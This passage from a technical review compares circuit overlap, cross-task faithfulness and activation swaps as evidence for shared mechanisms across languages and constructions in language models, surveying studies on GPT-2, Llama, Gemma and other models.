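$$D_{\text{En}} = D_{\text{Fr}} = s_1$$

The English and French circuits use different writing heads. If the MLP is included, the circuits share one of three nodes and one of five edges. Inserting the French plural state into an English singular sentence changes the state from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and the model produces "are". Inserting the French singular state leaves it at (−1, 0), and the model produces "is". The shared-mechanism hypothesis predicts both results.

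| Measure | Two-reader model | Two-writer model |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the writing heads | 1 | 0 |
| Node overlap of the whole circuits | 1 | 1/3 |
| Edge overlap | 1 | 1/5 |
| Cross-task faithfulness | 1 | 0 |
| English verb after a French plural | no preference | "are" |
| English verb after a French singular | no preference | "is" |

Cross-task faithfulness is 0 in the two-writer model because the English circuit excludes the French head. In the test on a French plural, that head therefore takes its value, −1, from the corrupted prompt, and the model predicts "est".

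### What a swap leaves untested

A swap tests the code at one location and everything the model does with it afterwards, but not how the model computed the state. In the two-writer model, the swap alone would not reveal that each language has its own head for detecting number.

Swapping at an earlier layer doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the researcher replaces the state at "keys" with the state at "clés" before either head has run. The French head responds to the French state and writes a 1, and the model again produces "are". The swap succeeds because both heads are available whichever language the sentence is in.

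Swapping the output of one head at a time, as Kumon and Yanaka do, would reveal the difference. The English head outputs nothing on a French prompt, so inserting its output into the English singular sentence removes the singular without adding a plural. The swap therefore fails at this head, even though swapping the whole state succeeds.

A successful swap also doesn't show whether the two languages use the same components to read the signal. If English and French had separate neurons that both responded to $s_1$, swaps in both directions would succeed. Those swaps would show that the languages use a common code for number and that each language's neurons can read the other's signal. Comparing the circuits could then show whether the same components write and read the signal in both languages.

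### How well overlap predicts transfer

The 2024 study by Hanna and colleagues was an early direct test of how closely circuit overlap is related to cross-task faithfulness. For each task, they took the smallest circuit they had found that preserved at least 85% of GPT-2 Small's performance, then ran it on every other task. Overlap and cross-task faithfulness were strongly correlated overall, at 0.86 for node overlap and 0.83 for edge overlap.

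Much of this correlation came from pairs of circuits that were nearly identical, which worked on each other's tasks, and pairs with almost nothing in common, which didn't. For pairs in between, overlap was a poor predictor of whether one circuit would work on the other's task. For example, the circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming an object's category, such as "gems" for diamonds, had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories, a difference that overlap can't predict because it is the same in both directions.

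The researchers also tried an asymmetric score, which measures the share of one circuit's parts that the other contains. It reflected the broad coverage of the large category circuit, but it overestimated how similar other pairs were.

An overlap score counts every part of a circuit equally, so it can be high even when the circuit lacks a few parts it needs to work. In indirect object identification, a model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Paul sat down, and Paul passed the salt to" and should continue with "Anna". An automatic method recovered at least 90% of the nodes in a circuit that researchers had identified by hand, yet the resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. In subject-verb agreement, circuits without the edge from the input to the first MLP failed even when they overlapped heavily with a working circuit.

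In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) extended the comparison to variants of a single task, which is closer to a change of condition. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter but keeping the relation between input and correct answer. For example, they used active and passive sentences for the indirect-object task. In GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they found a circuit for each variant where the model could do the task, then tested that circuit on other variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse on the target variant than the target's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

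| Result of transfer | Pairs of variants | Median edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Works in both directions | 43 | 0.54 |
| Works in one direction | 86 | 0.55 |
| Works in neither direction | 7 | 0.45 |

Knowing that two circuits overlap by about 0.55 is not enough to tell whether they work on each other's variants. The median overlap is lower for pairs that failed in both directions, but there are only seven such pairs. Also, 101 of the 136 pairs come from one task, in which the model must recall which object is in which box.

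Within that task, overlap was more informative. In Qwen2.5 7B, circuits for neighbouring positions in the list of boxes overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, while those for the first and eighth positions overlapped by 0.41. Transfer also weakened with distance. The circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

High faithfulness doesn't guarantee that a circuit contains only one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of addition problems and box questions and found a single circuit for the mixture in Llama 3.1 8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The separate circuits were no more faithful, and each failed on the other's task. Both separate circuits contained 28% of the mixed circuit's edges, while 15% appeared only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. A researcher who pooled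 English and French prompts could likewise find one faithful circuit that combined two mechanisms.

### The position of cross-task faithfulness

Cross-task faithfulness tests more than an overlap score but less than a swap. It gives more weight than an overlap score does to parts that affect the output more, but unlike a swap, it doesn't test whether one condition can use the other's signals.

In a 2025 study by Hanna and colleagues, cross-task faithfulness separated formal tasks, such as agreement, from functional ones, such as recalling facts and tracking objects, more clearly than overlap did. Median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. Median cross-task faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 across the two groups, depending on the direction.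 When the researchers grouped the tasks by these results, all the formal tasks formed one cluster.

A circuit can score well on this measure by including components that push the output towards the correct answer, even if it leaves out components that push against it. Its account of the mechanism is then incomplete. The same paper discusses this limitation and considers it acceptable for its own question, because even a shared set of helpful components would connect the formal tasks. The omission matters more for a claim that two languages use the same mechanism, since the model could use the same components to promote the correct verb in both languages but suppress the wrong verb differently in each.

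Circuit size also affects the result. Kisako and colleagues compared arithmetic in digits, such as "2 * 1 + 3", with the same arithmetic in words. The two circuits had a relatively high overlap and similar patterns of cross-task faithfulness. When the model was told to spell out the digits in the same expressions without calculating, the circuit was clearly different. But when the researchers kept a fixed 2.5% of the edges, the spelling circuit could also do some arithmetic. They attribute this to extra edges that spelling didn't need, and the effect weakened when they kept only enough edges to do the spelling task well.

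### Different templates, different circuits

Even two wordings in the same language can produce very different circuits. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The templates formed two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost none between them.

The authors conclude that the model uses redundant algorithms for a task that a person would solve in one way. The circuits do show that different components matter, but they may not show different algorithms. As in the two-writer model, different heads could detect the subject's number in the two groups of templates and still write the same code for later layers. Swapping states between the groups would test this. One result does suggest a deeper difference. When the authors used a circuit found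 on one prompt to push another prompt towards plural verbs, the model moved towards singular verbs.

Training can also change overlap without making mechanisms more alike. Wu and colleagues examined models in which training had forced most weights to zero. As the number of remaining weights fell, overlap increased to a similar extent between circuits for different templates of the same task and between circuits for different tasks. The models may have reused a smaller set of components for everything.

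*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) examines the signals as well as the components. To explain why an attention head attends to a particular word, the method identifies which earlier components contributed and along which directions. The overlap score then counts an edge as shared only if the direction matches too.

In GPT-2 Small, circuits for indirect objects split into two groups according to the order of the names. Both groups use head 9 in layer 9, which copies the correct name to the output, but its input signals differ greatly between the groups. Their summary vectors have a negative cosine similarity, so they point in partly opposite directions. When the correct name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, head 9 relies on more general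 cues about repeated structure.

This resembles the two-reader model, with one component responding to two codes, but the difference in signals doesn't show what a swap would do. In the toy model each code affects only its own language's verbs, whereas both signals in GPT-2 help the same head find a name. The head might therefore respond to either signal in either kind of sentence. It might also fail to respond, because attention depends on a match between two positions and a swap could change only one of them. A function vector is the sum of a few attention heads' outputs that makes a model perform a task. Function vectors for different prompt formats can come from the same heads but point in different directions, and that difference doesn't show what a swap would do either.

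Franco and colleagues also traced the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model. The model reused many components across languages. When the score included the signals, circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. This suggests that some signals are common to all four languages and others are specific to one. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with correlations of 0.83 for syntactic distance and 0.88 for genetic distance. These correlations rest on only six language pairs, and Franco and colleagues describe the multilingual results as suggestive.

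### A case built on shared components

In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) argued that a multilingual model uses a single circuit for indirect objects in English and Chinese. They gave BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, 50 prompts in each language and recorded how often each attention head made a large contribution. These frequencies correlated at 0.72 between the two languages, compared with 0.48 between the English prompts and a control, an unrelated English task on verb tense.

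In both English and Chinese, some heads detected the repeated name, others reduced attention to it, and others copied the remaining name. Nearly all the important heads had the same role in both languages. This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than overlap alone, because the same head could do a different job in each circuit.

Components can play the same role in two languages and still encode information differently. The single head in the two-reader model writes the subject's number in both languages, yet neither language can use the other's signal. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-2, trained on English, with a Chinese model of the same architecture and found largely the same algorithm in both. Because the two models were trained separately, they need not represent a repeated name along the same directions, so their activations need not be interchangeable. The study's evidence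 also supports a common algorithm for both languages in BLOOM. Inserting activations from Chinese prompts into English prompts would test whether the two languages also share the algorithm's signals.

### Using overlap to choose a swap

Overlap scores have some advantages over swaps. Comparing two circuits takes almost no compute once a researcher has found them, and the standard approximation scores every edge for a prompt pair in two forward passes and one backward pass. Testing edges individually in GPT-2 Small would take 32,491 separate runs. Overlap covers the whole path from input to output, while a swap tests one location at a time. Comparing circuits also creates no new activations, whereas a swap between languages can produce a state that neither language produces naturally. That state might activate a hidden pathway, a part of the model that is inactive on ordinary prompts.

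Measuring overlap is also a good way to locate differences. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen2-0.5B to complete sentences about the past in English, where the verb changes its form, and in Chinese, where it doesn't. Heads that copied the verb mattered in both languages, but the last few MLPs mattered mainly in English. Disabling those MLPs reduced the share of prompts with the correct verb as the top answer from 58% to 18% in English, but only from 25% to 24% in Chinese.

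Like a swap, an overlap score needs a ceiling, which here is the overlap between circuits from two samples of prompts in the same condition. Those circuits can already differ, so a score below 1 does not by itself indicate a difference between conditions. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) measures this ceiling in models that grade texts. Paraphrasing the instructions produced circuits that overlapped with the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped with each other. Only renaming the labels of the prompt's fields reduced the overlap noticeably. This differs from the sharp split between agreement templates in GPT-2 Small, but those templates changed the sentence the model had to process, while the paraphrases changed the instructions around a grading task.

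Feldhus and colleagues used overlap to decide what to swap. For each dataset, they found one circuit for rating a text from 1 to 5 and another for answering a question about the same text, such as a yes-or-no question. They took the components common to both circuits as a candidate for a shared judgement mechanism. They then copied these components' activations from a rating prompt that called for a high score into a classification prompt that the model would normally answer with "No".

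All of these swaps used components that both formats shared, but their success rates varied widely. In Qwen2.5 7B, the answer changed to the positive label in at least 99% of pairs on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences mean the same, and which of two responses is better. In Gemma 3 27B, the same procedure worked in 96.8% of pairs for sentence similarity, but in 0.7% for whether one sentence follows from another and in none for grammatical acceptability.

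The authors attribute the failures to later, format-specific parts of the model that turn a judgement into an answer word. The activations themselves might be specific to the rating format, but the authors consider this less likely because changing a single direction in the same components still changed the output. Every flip in this experiment went from a negative answer to a positive one, so the successes could still reflect a generic signal. Inserting activations from texts that deserve a low rating would test this.

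## Swapping whole states between languages

Translating single words makes it easier to rule out a generic signal, because each combination of concept and language has its own word. If a model that was about to write "lemon" in Chinese writes "book" in Chinese instead, the swap has changed the concept but not the language. Dumas and colleagues designed their experiments around such outcomes. They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta whose 32 layers they number from 0 to 31.

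### Language first, concept second

Each prompt shows five words with their translations, followed by a sixth word to translate. An English-to-French prompt, for example, pairs "lake" with "lac" and "seat" with "siège", then gives "cloud" and ends with the label "Français" and an opening quotation mark. The model should continue with "nuage". In the main experiment, the source prompt has a German word to translate into Italian, and the base prompt has a French word to translate into Chinese. The two words always name different concepts.

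The researchers first copied the state at the final quotation mark, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts. With "book" as the source concept and "lemon" as the base concept, the output depends on the layer as follows.

| Layer of the swap | Concept in the output | Language of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" (base) | Chinese (base) |
| 12–16 | "lemon" (base) | Italian (source) |
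| 17–31 | "book" (source) | Italian (source) |

Before layer 12, the state at the quotation mark encodes little more than its position in the template. The researchers tested this with source prompts that had the same layout but random words in random languages, so the model had no task to infer. Inserting states from these prompts at layers 0 to 11 did not lower accuracy. From layer 12, the state also encodes that the output should be Italian. The concept is still at the French word, which the swap leaves untouched, so later layers retrieve "lemon" from there and the model outputs "limone". By layer 17, the concept has also reached the final position, so the swap replaces it too.

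Llama 2 therefore determines the output language a few layers before the concept. The middle stage is weaker in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which suggests that the two steps overlap more in those models. Dumas and colleagues also note that Fierro and co-workers, in parallel work, found the opposite order when models recall facts.

The order also seems to depend on the output language. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) chose sentences that Gemma 3 4B translates well in one direction and badly in the other, and inserted the final state from the good run into the bad one. For comparison, they also inserted the state from a different sentence and an average over many sentences. At layer 16 of 34, all three states switched the output to English about equally well, so the effect did not depend on the sentence. Layer 17 was the first where the state from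 the matching sentence did better than the others, which suggests that it had begun to carry the sentence's content.

Most other output languages changed only at layers 22 to 24, and less often. At most 44% of outputs switched from Khmer to Chinese, and at most 12% from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish. Qian and Scherrer group English with other high-resource languages in the Latin script, which would explain why Italian appears so early in Llama 2. They found the same order (English, then content, then the final language) in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

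### Two explanations for the same output

Dumas and colleagues considered two explanations. The model might represent "book" independently of any language and then find the word for it in the output language. Or it might represent "book" differently in German and French, and have a separate translation mechanism for each pair of languages. Both fit the results so far, because in either case the final position can receive the output language first and the concept later.

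They also agree about a swap at the word itself. The researchers replaced the state at the last token of the French word with the state from the German word. They did this at a chosen layer and every later one because the prompt's final position collects the concept over several layers, roughly 16 to 20. When the replacement started at any layer up to 15, the model gave a very high probability to the Chinese word for "book". That word isn't the correct answer to either prompt, so the model was not copying the source's answer. But it might still have treated the inserted state as German and used a German-to-Chinese mechanism.

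### Averaging a concept over several languages

To separate the two explanations, the researchers took states for the same concept from five prompts. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. They then inserted the mean of the five states at the French word:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} h(\text{book}, L_i)$$

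If concept and language contribute separately to the state, as in the additive assumption, the mean is

$$\bar h \approx c + u_{\text{book}} + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} v_{L_i}$$

The concept term is the same in all five states, so averaging them leaves it unchanged. The average mixes only the language terms, and the model can still get the output language from the rest of the base prompt.

If each language has a separate code, averaging should make the Chinese word for "book" less likely. Suppose each of five languages sets its own coordinate to 1 for "book" and leaves the others at 0. The mean is then 0.2 in each coordinate. A German-to-Chinese mechanism that responds only to values above 0.5 would not respond. If weaker signals were enough, five mechanisms would respond at once and could interfere with each other.

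It became more likely than with a single German source, and its probability stayed very high for replacements starting at layers 0 to 15. The paper plots the gain but doesn't give a number. Averaging over five different lists of example words, all from German to Italian, did not help, so the gain came from mixing languages. Dumas and colleagues compare averaging across languages to a majority vote, in which the model's poor understanding of a word in one language matters less because the other languages agree. The gain also appeared in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

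The researchers also inserted the mean into a prompt that listed words with their dictionary definitions, placing it at the last word. Llama 2 then wrote a definition of the source concept. These definitions were at least as similar to reference definitions as those the model wrote when asked directly. States from translation prompts and from definition prompts worked about equally well, so the model can use the concept for more than translation.

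In the translation experiment, Chinese was both one of the input languages in the average and the output language of the base prompt, which weakens the argument. A fifth of the mean came from a Chinese word, and this might have been enough to produce that word even if the model encoded each language separately.

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) excluded English and both of the base prompt's languages from the average, which left 42 language pairs for a French-to-English prompt. They tested 256 pairs of nouns in EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages, and required the whole word to be correct, not just its first token. For most language pairs, the model produced the source concept at least about as often as it did in normal translation of that concept. This was already true early in training.

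The exclusion is incomplete for Chinese outputs because the average still includes Cantonese, which shares many written words with Mandarin. English and Russian outputs don't have this problem. Swaps improved English outputs most and Russian outputs least.

Körner and colleagues also inserted single states from prompts with the same two languages as the base prompt. Accuracy was similar to or lower than in normal translation, so the average of states from other languages did at least as well as this within-condition ceiling. The average's advantage may partly come from combining many prompts, since each state in the ceiling test came from only one.

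But a higher score doesn't always mean a better translation. The researchers read the outputs and found that averaging had changed which meaning of ambiguous words the model translated. The French "avocat" can mean "avocado" or "attorney", and averaging shifted the output to "attorney", matching the answer key. The model also wrote "tower" instead of copying the French "tour" into English. These changes make the size of the gain hard to interpret, but they have less effect on the case against separate codes, which requires only that averaging doesn't make translation worse.

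### One code or several compatible ones

Averaging can be harmless even if the languages use different codes. In the earlier example, each of the five languages has its own coordinate. If the later layers just add up the five values, a German state gives 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1, and the mean state gives 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1. The later layers therefore respond identically to both states, even though no two languages share a coordinate.

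The same holds for any linear reader. Its response to an average is the average of its responses, so if the swap works from each language separately, it must also work with the average. The experiment therefore counts against separate codes only if the later layers respond nonlinearly, for example by suppressing weak signals. Transformers contain many nonlinear steps, so the result is still evidence, but it is weaker than the contrast between the two explanations suggests.

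The gain from averaging may indicate that the codes are not identical. If the majority-vote explanation is right, some languages must represent the concept better than others, since otherwise averaging would have no weaker representations to correct. An earlier version of the work, *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* (Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), left open whether concepts and languages are entangled in subtler ways.

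Codes can also resemble each other in models that share no parameters. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) studied small models that had each learned only one language in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*. They ran an English model on a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and inserted its state at the country's name into another model as it processed a prompt about a different country. A swap counted as a success if it made the source country's capital more likely, so a random change should succeed about half the time.

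| State inserted into the German model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The German model's own state for the source country | 98% |
| English state after a rotation | 85% |
| Random vector with similar statistics | about 50% |
| English state without rotation | below 50% |

The researchers fitted the rotation on parallel sentences, not on questions about capitals. A rotation preserves all distances and angles between states, so its success means the two models arrange countries similarly, but along different directions. Across five languages, swaps with rotated states succeeded in 66–85% of cases, compared with 76–98% for swaps with the receiving model's own states.

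Models that learn from text in different languages can independently develop codes that arrange concepts similarly. That similarity alone would not explain the results in Llama 2, because Dumas and colleagues inserted states without rotating them to align the languages. The model must represent a concept in both languages along directions close enough for the same later layers to use. The shared-mechanism hypothesis requires this closeness, even if German and Russian states differ in parts those layers ignore. Swapping states at the word does not test how the model gets from each word to its concept.

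### Repairing wrong answers with English states

*Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied three multiple-choice tasks that take more than recognising a noun: answering questions about a passage, choosing the ending of a story, and identifying a cause or effect. The tasks covered 24 languages other than English. The paper introduced the Discriminative Alignment Index (DALI), which compares a model's states for each question in two languages. For a story with two possible endings, DALI is 1 if the model's state for the English story with each ending is closer to the state for its own translation than to the state for the translation with the other ending, and 0 otherwise.

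In 30 of 33 comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B, states were better aligned for questions the model answered correctly in both languages than for questions it got right only in English. The comparisons included two measures related to alignment, and only 8 of the differences were statistically significant. Alignment could also be a by-product of whatever makes a question easy.

They therefore took the questions that the model got right only in English and copied the English state into the parallel prompt at the same layer, at either the last or the second-to-last token. In Italian, the model had failed 148 questions from Belebele, a reading-comprehension test with four options per question. Inserting the English state at layer 14, at the second-to-last token, corrected 68.9% of them.

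The predicted output here is the one the English prompt produces anyway. If the swap corrects the output, Italian and English may share a mechanism, or the swap may have copied over an answer the model had already found in English. The following controls would help distinguish these possibilities.

| Source state | What it tests | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated English question with the same correct letter | Whether the swap imports only the letter | Yes |
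| Same English question with the options reordered | Whether the output follows the letter or the content of the answer | No |
| English passage edited so that another option is correct | Whether the output follows what the source passage says | No |
| Italian paraphrase that the model answers correctly | Whether an English state works better or worse than an Italian one | No |
| The failed Italian run, inserted into the English prompt | Whether the effect works in both directions | No |

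The matching English state corrected 68.9% of the questions. This includes 41.2% that the control, an unrelated state with the same answer letter, could not correct. Both states corrected the other 27.7%, which is close to the 25% expected from picking one of four letters at random, so the state at layer 14 probably contains little information about the letter itself. In the final layer, swaps at the last token correct almost every question, but only because they copy the finished answer.

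Qian and Scherrer ran a similar experiment on Belebele with Gemma 3 4B. Swapping in layer 17 states from the same question in a language the model had handled well raised accuracy to 71%, while states from other questions gave 26%. The other questions could have a different correct letter, so this comparison doesn't rule out that the swap simply copied the answer letter. The model gave the same answer as the source run in 80% of cases but was correct in only 71%, so in at least 9% of cases it reproduced a mistake from the source run.

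A swap that doesn't carry over the answer's letter can still carry over its content. For example, one Belebele passage describes how people fence, and the correct option is "In a duel format". The English state might already contain the idea of a duel, so the Italian run would only have to match it to an option. This would still require a code for the answer that both languages can use, but the model could process English and Italian passages differently. The reordered options would not rule this out, because the output would follow the content whether or not the model processes the passages in the same way. Swaps at the words of the passage, before the model has worked out the answer, would be more informative.

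The choice of questions also limits the conclusion. The model failed in every Italian run, but the shared-mechanism hypothesis is about how it succeeds in both languages. The experiment shows that the later layers can use English information when Italian processing has gone wrong. A more direct test would make the same swaps on questions that the model answers correctly in Italian, using source passages that call for a different answer.

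### Shared recall and separate wording

A model can also fail after the computation that its languages share. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2 7B and BLOOM-560M factual questions from a set of 2,619 facts in 17 languages, testing each model only in the languages it supports. They examined the intermediate layers with the logit lens, which converts a state into word probabilities as if it came from the last layer.

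In Llama 2, the correct answer starts to rise in the rankings around layer 12, both in English and in the question's language. From layer 28, the English word drops while the word in the question's language keeps rising. Between these layers, states for the same fact in two languages stay similar, while states for different facts of the same kind, such as the capitals of Canada and Spain, become less similar. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model finds the answer in a shared concept space and then converts it into the output language.

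When the model gets a question wrong, the correct answer in English often ranks first before the final layers. For example, when Llama 2 is asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, it ranks "Ottawa" first in intermediate layers but outputs the Chinese word for "Toronto". The model can thus find the right answer in a part that both languages use, then fail to convert it into Chinese.

This evidence comes from reading states without swapping them, but the researchers also tested it by intervening. For each language, they fitted a linear map from a late layer to the last one on questions the model had answered correctly, then replaced the layers in between with that map. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM, so some correct answers could be recovered before the final layers. But the net gain is only about a sixth of Llama 2's original errors,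 so either the linear map is too simple to recover the rest or many failures begin earlier.

Körner and colleagues found a similar limit in translation. Swaps into prompts with Russian or Chinese output never made the model more accurate than its normal translation from English into that language. Even when a swap supplies a concept in a usable form, the model can still fail to find the word for it in the output language.

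A swap can fail at this last step even when the two languages share a mechanism. If an English state for "Spain" is inserted into the Chinese question about Canada, the model might find "Madrid" but then write the wrong Chinese word. Scoring only the final word would count this as a failed transfer, even though the model had used the English state to find the right capital. Multiple-choice questions largely avoid this problem when the options are labelled with the same letters in every language, which may be one reason English states from the middle layers corrected so many Italian answers.

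## Carrying a learned direction from one language or construction to another

Inserting an English activation into a Chinese prompt can fail just because the model goes wrong at the last step, choosing the Chinese word. Researchers who study grammar can avoid this problem by swapping activations only between sentences in the same language. They train a direction on English sentences, such as one that controls whether the verb is singular or plural, and then use it for swaps between two French sentences.

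### What the design tests

Let $w$ be a direction of length 1 that DAS has learned from English pairs, and let $d$ be the difference between a French source state and a French base state. The swap adds $(w\cdot d)\,w$ to the base. For small changes, the effect on the French verb is roughly

$$E \approx (w\cdot d)(w\cdot r)$$

Here $r$ describes how strongly each part of the state affects whether the later layers favor "est" or "sont". Both factors have to be large, so French singulars and plurals must differ along the English direction, and the choice of the French verb must depend on it. Researchers apply the direction at the layer and position where they trained it, so success means both languages use the same direction in the same place with the same effect.

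Unlike a swap from French into English, this doesn't test whether the layers that choose the English verb can use a value computed from French. But no activation crosses between the languages, so a failure is less likely to result from mixing French and English activations.

The formula also shows how partial effects can arise. Suppose $d$ and $r$ point the same way, at an angle $\theta$ to the English direction. The English direction then has $\cos^2\theta$ times the effect of the best French one, which is half at 45 degrees and a quarter at 60 degrees. A random direction in a space of 2,000 dimensions would have, on average, 1/2,000 of the best direction's effect. An effect of a quarter is far above chance, even though the English and French directions are 60 degrees apart.

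### An English direction in Spanish sentences

In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024), Ferrando and Costa-jussà traced subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B. In both English and Spanish, head 7 in layer 13 has the largest effect on the verb. They ran principal component analysis on this head's outputs for English sentences to find the directions along which the outputs vary most. The first direction separated singular from plural subjects. A neuron in the same layer's MLP responds to this direction. Its activation is positive for plural subjects, which promotes "are" and "were", and negative for singular subjects, which promotes "is" and "has".

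The researchers then added a multiple of the English direction to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects, and the model switched to plural verbs. When they subtracted it from the head's output on sentences with plural subjects, the model switched to singular verbs. Other likely next words mostly stayed the same. In one example, "son" and "eran" ("are" and "were") replaced "es" and "era" ("is" and "was") among the ten most likely words, while "de" and "en" remained.

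This intervention is steering. It adds a fixed amount to the activation instead of taking a value from another sentence, so it tests only the second factor in the formula. For it to work, the Spanish verb has to respond to the English direction, but Spanish singulars and plurals need not differ along that direction.

Some of the neurons that use the signal also seem specific to certain languages. The MLP in layer 17 matters more in Spanish than in English, and it contains a neuron that fires only for plural subjects and promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English. In the newer Gemma 2 2B, the English direction reversed the preference in Spanish sentences with plural subjects but only weakened it when the subject was singular. Ferrando and Costa-jussà caution that two languages and one model family are too few to generalise from.

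### Seven English constructions

The same design can compare constructions within a language. In "I know who the man liked", the object of "liked" is "who", so the sentence can end after the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. "I know that the man liked" has no filler, so it needs an object after the verb, such as "him". Relative clauses, clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked") and topicalization ("The boy, the man liked") also have fillers and gaps.

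*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, by Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), covers seven such constructions in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained DAS directions on six constructions and tested them on the seventh. They measured the effect with a log odds ratio, which they call "odds":

$$\text{odds} = \log\frac{p(b)}{p(s)} + \log\frac{p'(s)}{p'(b)}$$

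Here $b$ is the continuation that fits the base sentence, $s$ is the one that fits the source, and $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities before and after the swap. Suppose the swap lowers the probability of "him" from 80% to 15% and raises that of a full stop from 10% to 60%. The score is log 8 + log 4, or about 3.5. A score of 0 means the swap had no effect. The score can be positive even if $b$ remains more likely than $s$. If "him" were still twice as likely as the full stop after the swap, the score would be log 8 − log 2, or about 1.4.

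The directions worked on the held-out constructions at every position in single-clause sentences, and significantly better than on two controls. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other had the same possible continuations as the filler-gap sentences but no filler, and the correct continuation depended on whether the verb needs an object, as "liked" does and "ran" does not. The weak effect on this second control suggests that the directions did more than raise the probability of a full stop.

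Unexpectedly, the score depended on whether the training and test sentences had the same kind of filler, either a person ("who the man liked") or a thing ("what the man built"). At the verb, a match raised the score by about 4.3. Having the tested construction in the training data raised it by only about 0.5, which was not statistically significant. The regression for the smallest model predicts that a direction would score about 10.8 on a new construction with the same kind of filler, but 7.1 on a familiar construction with the other kind.

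Transfer was also stronger between constructions with similar grammar, and directions learned from frequent constructions tended to transfer better than those learned from rare ones. Directions trained on one-clause sentences worked at the start of two-clause sentences, lost most of their effect at the first verb, and regained some of it by the second.

### Fifteen languages

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues extended the method to fifteen languages, though not every language has every contrast. Eleven, including English, are Germanic, Romance or Slavic, and the others are Farsi, Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

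| Phenomenon | English example | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | "The man near the cabinet is", "The men near the cabinet are" | 12 |
| Pronoun gender | "James lied because he", "Mary lied because she" | 13 |
| Filler-gap | "I know that she saw the", "I know what she saw." | 7 |

The researchers studied four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. Two, mGPT and Tiny Aya, are explicitly multilingual, and the other two are Llama 3.2 models trained on general web data. All four handle these sentences well, reaching at least 90% accuracy on 115 of the 128 combinations of model, language and phenomenon.

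They trained one direction for each language, layer and position, using sentences that the model processes correctly. They then tested each one on 100 new pairs in every language with the same contrast, and took the highest odds score across layers at each position.

They compared the results with two main controls. One used the unrelated continuations described earlier, such as "dog" and "run". The other applied a direction to a different phenomenon, for example a number direction to pronoun gender. Transfer between languages was significantly stronger than both controls for every phenomenon, model and position.

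Transfer was stronger between some languages than others. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts the odds score from the grammatical distance between two languages, as measured from a database of syntactic features. The table shows how much the score changes when the distance increases by one standard deviation.

| Phenomenon | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
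| Number agreement | −0.577 (subject) | −0.558 (preposition) | −0.432 (second noun) |
| Pronoun gender | −0.462 (name) | −0.320 (verb) | −0.498 ("because") |
| Filler-gap | −0.544 (filler) | −0.781 (subject) | −1.04 (verb) |

All nine coefficients are significant at p < 0.001. The score is a logarithm, so −0.577 means the odds ratio falls to about 56% of its previous value, and −1.04 means it falls to about 35%. Model size had no significant effect by itself, but distance mattered slightly more in larger models at three of the six agreement positions.

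Grammatical distance may not be the cause. In these languages, it correlates with the share of related words and the number of tokens two languages have in common, and the data are too sparse to separate these factors. But shared tokens can't explain all of the transfer, because transfer between languages with different scripts also exceeded the controls.

*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) gives reasons for caution about such gradients. For each of seventeen languages, Rahbar trained a probe on XGLM-1.7B to distinguish correct from incorrect agreement, then added the probe's direction to the model's activations while the model read another language. Each source language's direction worked better, on average, than random directions of the same size. This advantage seemed to shrink as the distance between the languages grew, with p = 0.0006 if the 272 language pairs are treated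 as independent observations. But the pairs aren't independent, because each language appears in 32 of them, and a test that treated the languages as the units gave p = 0.155.

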